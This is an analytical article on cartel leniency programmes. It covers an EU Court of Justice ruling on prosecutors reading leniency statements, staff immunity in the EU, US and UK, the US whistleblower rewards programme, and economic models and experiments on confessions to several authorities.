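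The prosecutors suspected the two companies and many others of rigging bids for public contracts between 2006 and 2020, an offence that carries up to three years in prison. The companies had applied for leniency in July 2019. In July 2021, eight days after the competition authority asked Austria's cartel court to reduce their fine, the prosecutors asked the same court for its file. They asked the competition authority for documents in October and received permission the next day. The companies got their reduced fine later that month. In December the prosecutors told the police to investigate further using the material.

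Austrian law requires public bodies to help one another and made no exception for leniency statements. It also gave suspects and victims a right to see the prosecutors' file. The prosecutors blocked access to the statements provisionally but refused to do so permanently. The companies argued that EU law protected the statements absolutely, even from prosecutors. An Austrian appeal court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether they were right.

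The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 30 October 2025* (2025) rejected absolute protection but limited who could read the file.

| | Prosecutors | Other suspects | Victims seeking compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leniency statement** | May receive it, if the transfer system does not undermine EU cartel law | May see it for their defence, subject to case-by-case limits | May not see it |
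| **Supporting documents** | May receive them on the same condition | Article 31(3) does not protect them | Article 31(3) does not protect them |

The ECN+ Directive has no rules on transfers to prosecutors, so the Court tested the Austrian system against the EU ban on cartels itself. Member states may decide how their public bodies help one another, but not in a way that makes the ban ineffective. Companies might stop confessing if their statements could reach anyone, so a statement must stay protected once it is in the prosecutors' file.

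Article 31(3) lets only the parties to the relevant proceedings see a leniency statement, and only to defend themselves. The Court held that suspects in the criminal case could rely on this provision because they have a right to a fair trial. An authority cannot refuse them access merely because the document is a leniency statement. It must examine the contents and show that a public interest, such as effective cartel enforcement, justifies withholding the statement. Victims have no such right of access, because they could then get around the protection EU law gives the statement by joining the criminal case.

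The ruling gives companies more protection from customers than from prosecutors. The Court said that access must not make the protection meaningless, but it did not explain in detail when a transfer would undermine cartel enforcement. The Austrian judges had also asked whether prosecutors could base further enquiries on the statements. The Court did not answer that question separately, though in discussing defence rights it assumed that accusations may rest on what a statement contains. A company considering a confession in Austria must therefore expect prosecutors to read it. Whether the managers it names can escape punishment depends on separate rules on staff immunity.

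The European Commission found similar gaps in other countries in its November 2024 review of the ECN+ Directive. Every member state put some limits on the use of leniency statements, but in "the vast majority", national law did not restrict access to a statement in all the proceedings where it might end up. In a few, the law also did not expressly limit how a company that had seen the file could use information from another company's statement.

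That review came out eleven months before the Court's ruling. National courts must now interpret their own laws in line with the ruling as far as they can, which may close some of the gaps without new legislation. This is still a weak guarantee for a company deciding whether to confess, because the company may have to go to court to stop others from reading its statement.

### Would automatic sharing help?

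Governments could drop waivers and require every authority to pass each confession to all the others. At present, if Firm A confesses only in Brussels, Firm B may hope that its conduct in Japan and Brazil stays secret for a while. Under automatic sharing, Firm A's confession would expose Firm B to every authority. Staying silent would be riskier, so Firm B would have more reason to confess first. Authorities that seldom receive leniency applications would hear about more cartels and could join the searches from the start.

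The same rule would make the first confession riskier. If Firm A suspects that Firm B has already reported the cartel to the Department of Justice, it has a reason to stay silent everywhere, and that reason would be stronger if the Commission had to send Firm A's statement to the Department. Firm A would also have to trust every authority on the list to keep the statement secure, because a leak from any one of them would be enough to warn the cartel or its customers.

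A company that is ready to file everywhere at once, and expects to be first everywhere, loses little from automatic sharing because it was going to tell every authority anyway. Automatic sharing mainly hurts companies that have lost one of the races or do not yet know where the cartel operated, and those companies may hold evidence that no one else will offer.

Article 31(6) is a reasonable compromise because it lets national authorities share a confession where the company has already accepted the risk by applying to the receiving authority, and otherwise protects the company from exposure. The drawback is that an authority to which nobody has applied may hear nothing, or only a general warning about an industry. The ICN and the EU's legislators both assume that wider disclosure would discourage confessions, which is plausible, but neither has quantified the effect.

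Under a bolder rule, authorities would share every confession automatically, but the receiving authorities could not use it against the company that confessed. Firm B would then face the full risk of exposure, while Firm A would face much less. The ban would be hard to enforce, because once Japanese officials had read Firm A's statement, they would know which offices to search and which managers to question. Firm A would struggle to prove that they could not have found the same evidence without the statement.

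## When the company is safe but its staff are not

Even a reliable promise not to use Firm A's confession against the company would do little to protect the sales managers who agreed the prices. A company can confess only through its employees, who explain the coded emails, say who attended the meetings and may have to repeat it all in court. The company confesses to avoid a fine, but an authority that can fine only companies has no similar reward to offer the employees. A prosecutor at home or abroad may also charge them with what they have just described.

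Suppose immunity would save Firm A €100 million but depends on a retired head of sales, who would risk prison by talking. Firm A can threaten to dismiss a current employee who refuses to help, but it has little leverage over a retired one. The ECN+ Directive's chapter *Leniency Programmes for Secret Cartels* allows for this by requiring the company to make current staff available for interviews, but only to make reasonable efforts to do so with former staff. A good lawyer will tell the retired head of sales to say nothing until a prosecutor has promised not to charge her, and getting that promise can use up much of a one-month marker.

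### Staff protection in Washington, London and Brussels

The US Antitrust Division prosecutes both companies and individuals, so it can promise leniency to both. Individuals face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Morrison Foerster. How far a company's leniency protects its staff depends on what the Division already knew when the company came forward.

Type A leniency, for a company that reports a cartel the Division has not yet heard about, protects all current directors, officers and employees who cooperate. Type B is for a company that comes forward later, when the Division has some information but not enough for a conviction that would stand. Under the leniency policy of the Justice Department (2022), the Division alone then decides which current staff to protect. Both types presumptively exclude former staff, though the Division may include those who offer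 substantial evidence that it does not already have, according to Daeryun Law's *What Is the DOJ Leniency Program?*

The National Law Review reports that the Division routinely covered executives in Type B cases until January 2017, when it changed its FAQs to allow it to exclude "highly culpable" staff, a term it did not define. The FAQs had also advised companies to include former employees in their applications, but the Division reversed that advice at about the same time, according to the defence lawyers' magazine For the Defense.

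These changes let the Division charge the executives who ran a cartel even when their company has confessed. But those executives often know the most, and the company now has to ask for their help without being able to promise them anything. A company that dismisses a guilty manager before it has secured leniency may make this problem worse, because the manager may then count as former staff.

The UK also gives one authority power over both companies and individuals. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, individuals face up to five years in prison for the criminal cartel offence. The CMA can give someone a "no-action letter", which protects them from prosecution for that offence. If a company reports a cartel before the CMA has started investigating and qualifies for guaranteed immunity, its current and former staff can get the same protection by cooperating. Once an investigation is open, the CMA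 has more discretion over whether to grant protection. Its letters do not cover other offences, such as bribery, or prosecutions in Scotland, where the Lord Advocate decides whether to prosecute.

The European Commission cannot promise staff protection from prosecution, because it can grant immunity only from the company's fine and cannot tell a prosecutor in Vienna or Washington whom to charge. Within the EU, staff depend for that protection on the national laws that implement Article 23 of the ECN+ Directive.

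| Authority where the company is first | Current staff who cooperate | Former staff who cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **US Antitrust Division, if it knew nothing** | Protected | Usually excluded |
| **US Antitrust Division, if it already had information** | The Division decides | Usually excluded |
| **UK CMA, before an investigation** | Protected, except in Scotland | Protected, except in Scotland |
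| **European Commission** | Only Article 23 | Only Article 23 |
| **National authority in the EU** | Article 23 | Article 23 |

### How Article 23 protects staff

Article 23 requires member states to protect the current and former staff of companies that apply for immunity, including those that apply to the Commission. For penalties outside the criminal law, such as a personal fine, it sets three conditions:

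- the company has disclosed its part in the cartel and was the first to give the authority pursuing the case the evidence required for immunity
- the employee actively cooperates with that authority
- the company applied before officials made the employee aware of the proceedings that could lead to the penalty.

To escape criminal penalties, the employee must also cooperate with the prosecutor. If the employee doesn't, the prosecutor may continue with the case.

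The first condition, read literally, does not depend on how the company behaves later. If Firm A lost its immunity by warning other cartel members, as Deltafina did, staff who had kept cooperating could still be safe. This is sensible because a sales manager cannot control what the board does.

The article protects nobody at a company that applies only for a reduced fine. Firm B's managers may supply the evidence that corroborates Firm A's account and still face prosecution for their own part in the cartel. When an authority needs a second witness, Firm B's board may therefore be willing to cooperate while its managers are not.

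**The exception for prosecutors.** Some legal systems require prosecutors to pursue crimes they know about, which would conflict with a blanket promise of immunity. Article 23 therefore lets a member state choose a weaker rule, under which the authorities may waive or reduce an employee's criminal penalty to the extent that the employee's help in uncovering the cartel outweighs the interest in punishing them.

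The most useful witnesses will find it hard to predict whether they will be punished. An assistant who booked the hotel rooms for the meetings has little to fear but can't reveal much. The manager who chaired the meetings can reveal far more, but a prosecutor also has more reason to want that manager punished. Neither the manager nor the company can know before they confess how the prosecutor will weigh the manager's help against the manager's role.

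The authority investigating the company may be in a different country from the prosecutor investigating the manager. Article 23 makes the competition authority in the prosecutor's country responsible for ensuring contact between the two. Otherwise, a prosecutor in one member state might not know that a manager was already cooperating with an authority in another.

In its November 2024 review, the European Commission found gaps in all these parts. A few member states did not protect staff from administrative or criminal penalties, or did so only if each employee applied individually for immunity. One country gave its public prosecutor wide discretion over whether to charge or penalise staff. Several member states did not specifically require their competition authority to ensure contact with prosecutors.

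The requirement for individual applications could leave many people unprotected. Firm A's lawyers would have to identify every employee at risk, including some who left years ago, and persuade each one to file in a country where they may never have worked. The lack of a contact duty matters less if the manager's own lawyer tells the prosecutor about the cooperation, though the prosecutor may want confirmation from an official source.

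The Commission did not name the countries. It also reported that some member states had introduced protection from criminal penalties for staff only when they implemented the directive, so protection has improved but remains uneven.

### One manager, three jurisdictions

Suppose Keller, a current sales manager at Firm A, agreed with Firm B on pump prices in Europe and the United States. She also coordinated bids for public contracts in Austria, where bid rigging carries up to three years in prison. Firm A files first in Brussels, but Firm B files first in Washington.

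| | Firm A | Keller |
|---|---|---|
| **Brussels** | Immunity from the fine if it keeps cooperating | The Commission cannot punish her |
| **Austria** | No separate fine if the Commission takes the whole case | Article 23 should protect her if she cooperates with the Commission and the prosecutor |
| **Washington** | Faces prosecution | Faces up to ten years in prison |

Firm A's immunity depends on full cooperation, so the firm will press Keller to give the Commission an interview. If she refuses, she loses her protection under Article 23 and can be prosecuted in Austria. If she agrees, the Commission will have a detailed account of conduct for which American prosecutors can charge her.

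Firm A largely controls whether that account reaches Washington, because the company signs the confidentiality waiver. Keller would want it to refuse, but Firm A may want to plead guilty in the United States and earn a lower fine by cooperating. A full waiver would then help the company and harm her. She needs her own lawyer from the first day, because Firm A's lawyers cannot advise both sides of that conflict.

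Keller cannot solve the American problem by confessing to the Division herself, because individual leniency is available only if the Division does not already know about the cartel, and Firm B has reported it. She can offer evidence that Firm B's witnesses lack and ask for an agreement not to prosecute her, or she can plead guilty and hope for a shorter sentence. Either way, she bargains from a weaker position than a Firm B manager who did the same things.

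Keller could also lose her protection in Austria after telling the Commission everything, for a reason she could not influence. Suppose the Commission keeps most of the case but leaves the Austrian bids to the national authority, and Firm B applied to that authority a day before Firm A. Her protection under Article 23 depends on her company's application to the authority pursuing the case, and Firm A is second in Austria.

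If Keller had retired before the applications, Article 23 would treat her the same way. In the United States, retirement could have left her unprotected even if Firm A had filed first, because Type A leniency presumptively excludes former employees. The American system therefore gives the least protection to retired managers, who also have the least reason to help the company.

### Employees who apply on their own

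Since 1994, the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy for Individuals* has let people seek leniency from the Division without their employer. The handbook chapter *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program* explains that the policy deliberately creates friction between a company and its guilty staff. A board that hopes to keep a cartel secret has to worry that its own managers, as well as Firm B's, might report it.

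Individual leniency gave guilty employees little reason to break with their employers, according to King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), by a former Division section chief who helped launch that programme. An employee who stayed quiet might never be caught, and if the company applied for leniency, its application might protect the employee too. Waiting is riskier for a former employee. Once the company reports, individual leniency is no longer available because the Division already knows about the cartel, and the company's own leniency probably will not cover someone who has left.

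In July 2025 the Division gave employees a second reason to come forward by offering them money. A whistleblower can qualify for a reward if:

- the report is voluntary, which means that it comes before a formal demand such as a grand jury subpoena, and that the person had no existing duty to provide the information
- the information is original, meaning that the Division and its partners at the postal service do not already have it from another source
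- the case leads to criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million
- the crime affected the postal service.

The programme has a postal condition because it uses the postal service's legal powers to pay rewards. The condition excludes few cartels, since sending invoices or price-fixed goods by mail can be enough to meet it. Someone who took part in the cartel can also qualify, unless that person coerced others or was clearly its leader or originator.

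The reward is normally between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, although the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* page says that payment remains at the Division's discretion. A $100 million fine would therefore bring a whistleblower $15 million to $30 million, while a $900,000 fine would bring nothing. Several whistleblowers can share a reward, but together they cannot receive more than 30% of the money recovered. King & Spalding expects that rewards in the largest cases could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

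The first reward was much smaller. In January 2026, the Justice Department announced in *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* that an unnamed person would receive $1 million, about 30% of a $3.28 million fine against EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used vehicles. EBLOCK had bought another auction platform whose employees were rigging bids with a second company, and it did not promptly stop them. The Postal Service was involved because the conspirators had mailed documents, including car titles.

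### Which report closes which door

The reward programme and the leniency policy affect each other. In March 2026 Glad, the acting head of the Division's criminal enforcement, described a new race, "insider versus company", alongside the old one between companies. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech that May, he warned that a company could lose its chance of leniency while its general counsel was still arranging the next meeting. According to Morrison Foerster, he added in September that information the Division received through one programme could change what remained available through the other.

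Suppose the Division knows nothing about the pump cartel, and no other company has applied.

| Who reaches the Division first | What Firm A can still get | What its employees can still get |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A, with a marker** | Type A leniency | Protection for current staff who cooperate, but probably no rewards |
| **An uninvolved employee, with a tip** | Type B leniency at most | Rewards for original information, and protection only if the Division agrees |
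| **A guilty employee who gets individual leniency** | Probably no leniency | Immunity for that employee, and perhaps a reward |

A tip from one employee can weaken the protection of all the others. If the tip arrives a day before Firm A's application, Firm A can no longer get Type A leniency, and the Division may choose which of the firm's managers to protect. Individual leniency hurts the company's chances even more, because under the Division's FAQs only one company or individual can receive leniency for each conspiracy.

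Firm A's marker makes its employees less likely to receive a reward. An employee whose company has applied for leniency has a duty to cooperate, so the Division will probably not treat that person's information as voluntary. King & Spalding give this as another reason for companies to apply quickly. They acknowledge that the programme's rules do not expressly disqualify everyone at a leniency applicant, and advise lawyers to ask the Division about this when they request the marker.

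If an employee tells the company's legal or compliance staff first and the Division within 120 days, the Division uses the date of the internal report when it considers a reward. The rule is meant to encourage internal reporting. Suppose a Firm A engineer reports the emails internally on 1 March, Firm A obtains a marker on 15 March, and the engineer contacts the Division on 20 June. When the Division considers a reward, the engineer's report counts from 1 March, before Firm A had a marker or the engineer had a duty to cooperate. The engineer could therefore argue that the information was voluntary. The Division could reply that it already had the information from Firm A by June. Firm A should keep its place in the leniency queue either way, because the rule applies only to rewards.

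Employees can still earn a reward after an investigation has started. King & Spalding point out that they can do so by explaining coded language or identifying another participant, provided the Division did not already have that information. The Division can therefore use rewards to recruit more witnesses at companies that were too late for leniency. The reward programme itself does not guarantee that these witnesses will avoid prosecution, so a guilty employee should seek a separate agreement before saying much.

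Companies may respond to this pressure by reporting too soon. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate fraud programme that pays an up-front award for tips leading to criminal charges. Experts quoted in Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* warned that hurrying to report before a whistleblower could sometimes backfire. A company that rushes to request a cartel marker runs the same risk.

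### Do rewards taint testimony?

Defence lawyers argue that the programme will weaken the Division's cases at trial. A witness who stands to receive millions of dollars from a conviction has a reason to exaggerate, and a defence lawyer can tell the jury so. If jurors stop believing the witness, they may acquit defendants whom a disinterested witness would have helped to convict.

Glad replied in March 2026 that every cooperating witness has credibility problems. Cartel prosecutions have always relied on insiders who wanted something in return, and prosecutors check their stories against documents and other evidence. He added that defence lawyers had not made this complaint when their own clients testified in return for leniency. In his view, the reward programme only makes one kind of incentive formal and visible. He also said that a whistleblower who comes forward early can help investigators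 obtain wiretaps and run undercover operations, which make a case less dependent on testimony.

Glad is right that avoiding prison can be as strong a motive as money, but his reply does not address how the two incentives differ. A manager with leniency has to cooperate truthfully and keeps that protection even if the jury acquits the other defendants. A whistleblower gets nothing unless the Division recovers at least $1 million, and gets more as the recovery grows, so the whistleblower has a direct interest in the cartel appearing large.

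The objection is therefore strongest when the whistleblower's own memory is the main evidence of how long the cartel lasted or which products it covered, and much weaker when the whistleblower hands over emails that a jury can read for itself. EBLOCK's case tested neither side's argument, because the company avoided a trial by agreeing to a deferred prosecution. Glad reported a surge in tips without saying how many had arrived, so it is too early to tell whether the programme produces more convictions or only more leads.

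## What economic models say about several independent authorities

For more than two decades, economists have modelled the choice between confessing and staying silent, nearly always with a single authority. In the two-firm payoff table, Firm A and Firm B chose only once. Real cartels run for years, so most models let the firms choose again in every period. A member stays loyal as long as it values the cartel's future profits more than what it could gain now by undercutting or reporting its partners.

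### When leniency breaks a cartel and when it shelters one

In *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003), the authority moves first. It sets the full and reduced fines and divides its staff between checking industries for signs of collusion and building cases. The firms then decide whether to collude and what to do if an investigation opens. They can agree that everyone will confess or that nobody will. Any firm that confesses pays the reduced fine, even if it was not first.

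Leniency has two opposite effects. It makes firms more likely to confess, which interrupts the cartel and spares the authority a long prosecution. But it also makes forming a cartel cheaper, because members know they can avoid most of the fine by confessing.

Leniency can make a cartel worth forming when fines alone would have deterred it. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of a cartel's two members earns an extra €10 million a year. The authority investigates in 40% of years, convicts in 90% of investigations, and fines each member €100 million. Without leniency, each member would pay an average of €36 million a year in fines, so the cartel is not worth forming. If both can escape the fine by confessing once an investigation opens, they lose only the extra profit in those years. Each then gains an average of €6 million a year, which makes the cartel worth forming.

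If only the first to confess escapes a fine, both will rush to apply, and each has an even chance of paying €100 million. The average fine is then 0.4 × 50 = €20 million a year, so the cartel is again not worthwhile. According to the survey *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* by Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent (2023), Harrington (2008) and Chen and Rey (2013) reached the general version of this result. In their models, the best programme gives full immunity to the first firm and nothing to the rest, because that maximises the temptation to cheat on the cartel. Spagnolo (2004) went further, finding that it may be best to pay the first applicant a reward equal to the fines on all the others.

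Motta and Polo thought it politically unfeasible to reward guilty firms. In an earlier version of their paper, they also found that limiting leniency to the first firm made it less effective. Their disagreement with Harrington probably comes from different measures of success. Motta and Polo focus largely on ending existing cartels, while Harrington's result concerns how hard it is to hold a cartel together.

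Motta and Polo conclude that an authority with a limited budget should offer leniency, despite the risk of sheltering cartels, and set the reduced fine at zero. Such an authority cannot prevent every cartel, and confessions free its staff to open new cases. But it needs enough staff to make conviction a real threat, and it must accept confessions after an investigation has started, because no firm in the model confesses before then, when the risk of a fine is too low.

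American practice fits this result fairly well. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) reports that, according to defence lawyers, 80% to 90% of US applications came after an investigation had opened. The other 10% to 20% are harder to explain if firms fear only the authority, but firms may also fear that another member will confess first. Harrington (2013) studied a cartel that has already ended and whose former members are unsure how likely the authority is to discover it. He found that a firm may confess because it worries that another will. Gärtner (2022) found that uncertainty about the future can make leniency extremely powerful, since each member wants to act before the others do.

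In other models, leniency may backfire. Hinloopen and colleagues cite Harrington and Chang (2015), who showed that this may happen where fines are low and the authority neglects its other cases to work on confessions. Emons (2020) assumes that firms choose how strongly to collude and can still apply for leniency after an investigation has begun, and finds that leniency may then be useless or even counterproductive.

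### Two global firms and two authorities

The closest formal treatment of separate leniency programmes comes from Choi and Gerlach (2010), in *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation*. Two identical firms sell the same product in two identical countries, each with its own authority and its own leniency programme. In every period:

1. The firms decide whether to collude.
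2. They set their prices.
3. Each authority may receive a lead, in which case it opens an investigation.
4. The firms decide, at the same moment, whether to confess to one authority, both or neither.
5. An authority that has received no confession may still convict them.
6. The firms collect their profits and pay any fines.

The first firm to confess to an authority pays no fine there, and the second pays the full fine. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. A conviction stops the cartel in that country for one period, after which the firms can start again. But if one firm betrays the other, by undercutting it or by confessing where they had agreed to stay silent, they never collude again in either country.

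When the authorities share no information, global firms confess less often than firms that operate in only one country, and they can sustain cartels that local firms cannot. This is because global firms can agree to confess in one country and stay silent in the other.

The table applies the model to invented numbers. Each firm earns €10 million a year from the cartel in each country, and the fine is €120 million. An authority receives a lead in 5% of years and convicts the cartel half the time if no firm confesses. The firms value a euro next year at 85 cents today. The figures for the global firms assume that both authorities have just opened investigations.

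| In € million per firm | Local firms, silent | Global firms, silent in both countries | Global firms, silent in one and confessing in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average loss this year from silence** | 55 | 110 | 55 |
| **Value of the cartel's future** | 38.3 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| **Does the silence hold?** | No | No | Yes |

A local firm would save 55 by confessing and lose future profits worth only 38.3, so it confesses. Global firms that try to stay silent in both countries would each save and lose twice as much, so they confess too. If they instead agree to confess in one country, each can save only 55 by breaking its silence in the other but would still lose future profits from both, so they stay silent there.

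With these numbers, a local cartel would confess whenever the local authority opened an investigation. A global cartel would not confess to an authority that investigated alone. If both authorities investigated, it would confess to only one of them.

This result depends on the firms being able to restart the cartel after a conviction. Choi and Gerlach write that a longer interruption would not change the pattern, but a sales manager who has just given evidence to prosecutors may be harder to recruit again than the model assumes. The model also leaves out much of the race that Firm A faced on its filing day. Both firms apply at the same time, there are no markers, and nobody confesses before an investigation has opened. The model therefore explains how several authorities can lose confessions that a single authority would have obtained, but not how they might attract the first report of an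 unknown cartel.

### What changes when the authorities share

Choi and Gerlach then let the authorities share leads and the evidence from their own investigations, while keeping confessions confidential. A lead in either country now opens an investigation in both, and a conviction in either leads to a conviction in the other. If each authority has a 50% chance of convicting on its own, the firms now have a 75% chance of being convicted in both countries. In the model, this sharing never reduces the number of confessions, and it deters some cartels from forming.

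They cite real cases in which evidence crossed a border this way. US prosecutors won convictions in the thermal fax paper case with the help of a Canadian database of documents. But in a ductile pipe cartel case, the Canadian authority obtained a guilty plea in 1995, while the US authorities closed their own investigation for lack of evidence.

Also sharing confessions has mixed effects, because a firm that confesses to one authority then gives the other the evidence to convict it. The next table shows the average fines per firm when both authorities are investigating, the fine is €100 million in each country, and the authorities already share leads and evidence. It leaves out the cartel's profits.

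| Average fines in € million | Each authority has a 25% chance of convicting | Each authority has a 40% chance of convicting |
|---|---|---|
| **Both firms stay silent** | 87.5 | 128 |
| **Both confess to one authority, which keeps it confidential** | 75 | 90 |
| **Both confess to one authority, which shares it** | 150 | 150 |
| **Both confess to both authorities** | 100 | 100 |

With confidentiality, the firms do best in either column by confessing to only one authority. Once the authorities share confessions, confessing to only one costs the firms 150, an average of 50 at the authority where they applied and the full 100 at the other. If the authorities are weak, the firms then do best by staying silent, and the authorities lose the one confession they would have had under confidentiality. If the authorities are stronger, the firms confess to both.

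In the model, if each authority has less than about a 29% chance of convicting, no fine is high enough to make confessing to all of them cheaper for the cartel than staying silent. Very high fines may still tempt one firm to confess on its own. When fines are high enough, authorities can also prevent some cartels from forming by sharing confessions with each other.

Choi and Gerlach conclude that authorities are right to be cautious about sharing what applicants tell them. This caution suits weak authorities best. Strong authorities could share confessions and receive more of them, provided firms know how strong those authorities are.

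Marx and colleagues found a similar trade-off for one authority and several products. In their model, prosecutors ask a convicted firm whether it is colluding in other products and punish it more heavily if it hides another cartel. This can lead to more confessions for the first product but fewer convictions for the rest. Firms may set up "sacrificial" cartels in minor products, which they can report to protect the profitable ones. The authority can respond by investigating a convicted firm's other products more often, but the firm then has less reason to confess to the first cartel.

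### Authorities that would rather not know

Choi and Gerlach assume that authorities investigate every lead they receive. Garcia, Paz y Miño and Torrens (2017), in *Of Course Collusion Should be Prosecuted. But Maybe*, drop that assumption. Their model has no leniency, and its home authority counts domestic firms' profits as a benefit. If it prosecutes a cartel, the foreign authority learns how to prove the same cartel abroad, and the home firms lose their foreign profits. The home authority may therefore delay a case it could win. A government with a leading AI company could have a similar reason to delay acting on a report that the company had broken a treaty.

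Delay makes less sense if the foreign authority can find the cartel itself, because the profits will not last anyway. A merged authority would prosecute without delay, but in a model with one industry, the home country loses from the merger and opposes it. If each country is home to the firms in a different industry, both can gain from the merger.

Garcia and colleagues note that only 19 of the 139 companies that received US antitrust fines above $10 million between 1995 and 2017 were American. They would expect this if the United States went easy on its own firms, but the number could also be low because most large cartels had few American members.

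An authority might also rely on another authority's leniency program instead of offering its own. *Coordinating Antitrust Policies Against International Cartels* (Kawagoe, Takizawa and colleagues, 2007) models two authorities that choose between leniency and ordinary investigations when news of a cartel in one country reaches the other. If both want to collect as much as possible in fines, one may offer leniency while the other doesn't and uses the information that reaches it from the first.

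### Five authorities in an invented example

None of these models has more than two authorities, but a simpler calculation with invented numbers can cover the five that Firm A contacted on its filing day. Suppose each would fine the firm €100 million and has a 20% chance of detecting the cartel if Firm A stays silent. Staying silent then costs the firm an average of 5 × 0.2 × €100 million = €100 million in fines. This calculation leaves out the cartel's profits and any claims from customers.

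Let *q* be the chance that Firm A gets immunity from any one authority if it confesses. If it doesn't get immunity, it pays that authority's fine in full. Confessing to all five then has an expected cost of €500(1 − *q*) million, which is €150 million at *q* = 0.7 and €50 million at *q* = 0.9. Firm A should confess once *q* passes 0.8. If the authorities halved the fine for firms that confess too late for immunity, the threshold would be 0.6.

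So far, the number of authorities does not change the threshold, because doubling the number to ten would double both the cost of silence and the cost of confession. The threshold depends instead on whether something connects the authorities, such as a rival that may report to all of them or a rule that they share what they detect.

| Situation | Average cost of silence, € million | Confession is cheaper once *q* passes |
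|---|---|---|
| **Five separate authorities** | 100 | 0.80 |
| **A 30% chance that a rival reports to all five** | 220 | 0.56 |
| **No rival, but a detection by one reaches all five** | 336 | 0.33 |
| **Both the rival and shared detection** | 385 | 0.23 |

With the rival, Firm A pays 500 in 30% of cases and an average of 100 in the rest, which gives 150 + 70 = 220. The rival also reduces Firm A's chance of being first. If the rival would beat Firm A to every authority half the times it reports, *q* drops from 0.7 to about 0.6, still above the threshold.

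With shared detection, Firm A escapes only if all five authorities miss the cartel, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The expected cost of staying silent is therefore 0.672 × 500, or about 336. With ten authorities, the chance of escape would fall to 11%. These figures assume that each authority looks for cartels independently. If all five relied on the same customers' complaints, they would tend to find or miss the cartel together, and sharing would add much less to the expected cost.

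### Confessing to only one of the five

Now suppose Firm A is certain to be first in Brussels but has an even chance of being first at each of the other four authorities. The table shows its average cost, in € million, under four sharing rules.

| | Nothing shared | Only detections shared | Only confessions shared | Both shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Silence** | 100 | 336 | 100 | 336 |
| **Confession in Brussels only** | 80 | 236 | 400 | 400 |
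| **Confession to all five** | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Cheapest choice** | Brussels only | All five | Silence | All five |

If the authorities share no information, Firm A confesses in Brussels and accepts a 20% risk of conviction by each of the other four. If the Commission passes on the confession, the other four can convict Firm A, and confessing costs it €400 million. Firm A would then do better to stay silent, and the authorities would receive no confession.

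Sharing detections has the opposite effect, because it makes silence riskier without making confession riskier. Firm A then confesses to all five authorities whether or not they also share confessions, so in this example they gain nothing by sharing confessions as well. This is closer to Choi and Gerlach's result for weak authorities than to their result for strong ones, where sharing confessions brought in more of them.

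### One queue instead of five

If the five authorities replace their separate queues with one and Firm A's chance of immunity stays at *q* = 0.9, the average cost of confessing stays the same, but the possible outcomes change.

| | Five separate queues | One shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| **Average cost** | €50 million | €50 million |
| **Chance of paying nothing** | 59% | 90% |
| **Chance of paying all five fines** | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

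With a shared queue, a company gets leniency from every authority or from none. This suits a company whose managers would go to prison after a single conviction in certain countries, because it is much more likely to be protected everywhere than it would be with separate queues. It is worse for a company that could survive one or two fines but not five, because the company is also more likely to be fined everywhere. In practice the two systems would differ less, because a company that is slow to file in Tokyo is probably slow in Washington too.

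A shared queue lowers the average cost of confessing only if it raises *q*. Replacing five filings with one might do this, because a rival would have less time to file first and there would be fewer descriptions of the cartel that could fail to match. If this raised *q* from 0.7 to 0.85, the average cost of confessing would fall from €150 million to €75 million, and Firm A would confess instead of staying silent.

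With a shared queue, Firm A could also learn its place before handing over any evidence. At *q* = 0.7, it would learn 70% of the time that it was first and could confess without paying anything. The other 30% of the time, it could keep its evidence to itself. If the rival ahead of it later abandons its marker, Firm A's silence may still cost only the usual €100 million, for an average of 0.3 × 100 = €30 million over all cases. If the rival completes its application, Firm A will probably pay all five fines, and the average is €150 million, as before. Separate authorities can also give early answers, but each may require Firm A to commit to an application before it has heard from the rest.

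### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested leniency in experiments where volunteers, usually students, play firms and earn money according to their firm's profits. Hinloopen and colleagues tabulate ten such studies. Each market had two to four firms, and the authority's chance of discovering an unreported cartel ranged from zero to 20%.

Most of the early results favoured leniency. In *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008), three firms faced a 15% chance of detection. The first to report escaped the fine, the second paid half and the third paid it in full. Leniency led to fewer cartels, and those that formed broke up sooner and were less successful at raising prices.

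*Fines, Leniency and Rewards* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with two firms and a 10% chance of detection. Leniency deterred cartels but made those that survived more stable, apparently because the players expected lower prices after a report. When the experimenters added rewards for whistleblowers, prices fell to the competitive level, which supports Spagnolo's theory.

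*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011), by the same team, tested an authority that could never find a cartel by itself, so a cartel could be punished only if one of its members reported it. A high fine still strongly deterred cartels. This counts against Motta and Polo's result that nobody confesses before an investigation, and supports the models in which firms fear each other. Chowdhury and Wandschneider (2018) likewise found that leniency worked better with a high fine and a 10% chance of detection than with a lower fine and a 20% chance.

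These results weaken when the players can talk freely. Many early experiments allowed them to exchange only proposed prices, whereas real cartel members meet and reassure each other. In *The leniency rule revisited*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen let three firms communicate openly and gave immunity only to the first to report. Leniency had no significant effect on cartels or prices. Dijkstra and colleagues (2021) also allowed free conversation and found that leniency deterred cartels no better than ordinary enforcement.

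Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, kept the open chat and added compensation for customers. Two firms chose prices from 1 to 10. Each earned 5 if both charged 10, compared with 0.5 under competition. A firm that charged 9 while its partner charged 10 could earn 9. The authority investigated 20% of the time and proved the cartel in 75% of those cases, and the fine was 5. The first firm to report before an investigation paid no fine, and a firm that reported afterwards paid 1.

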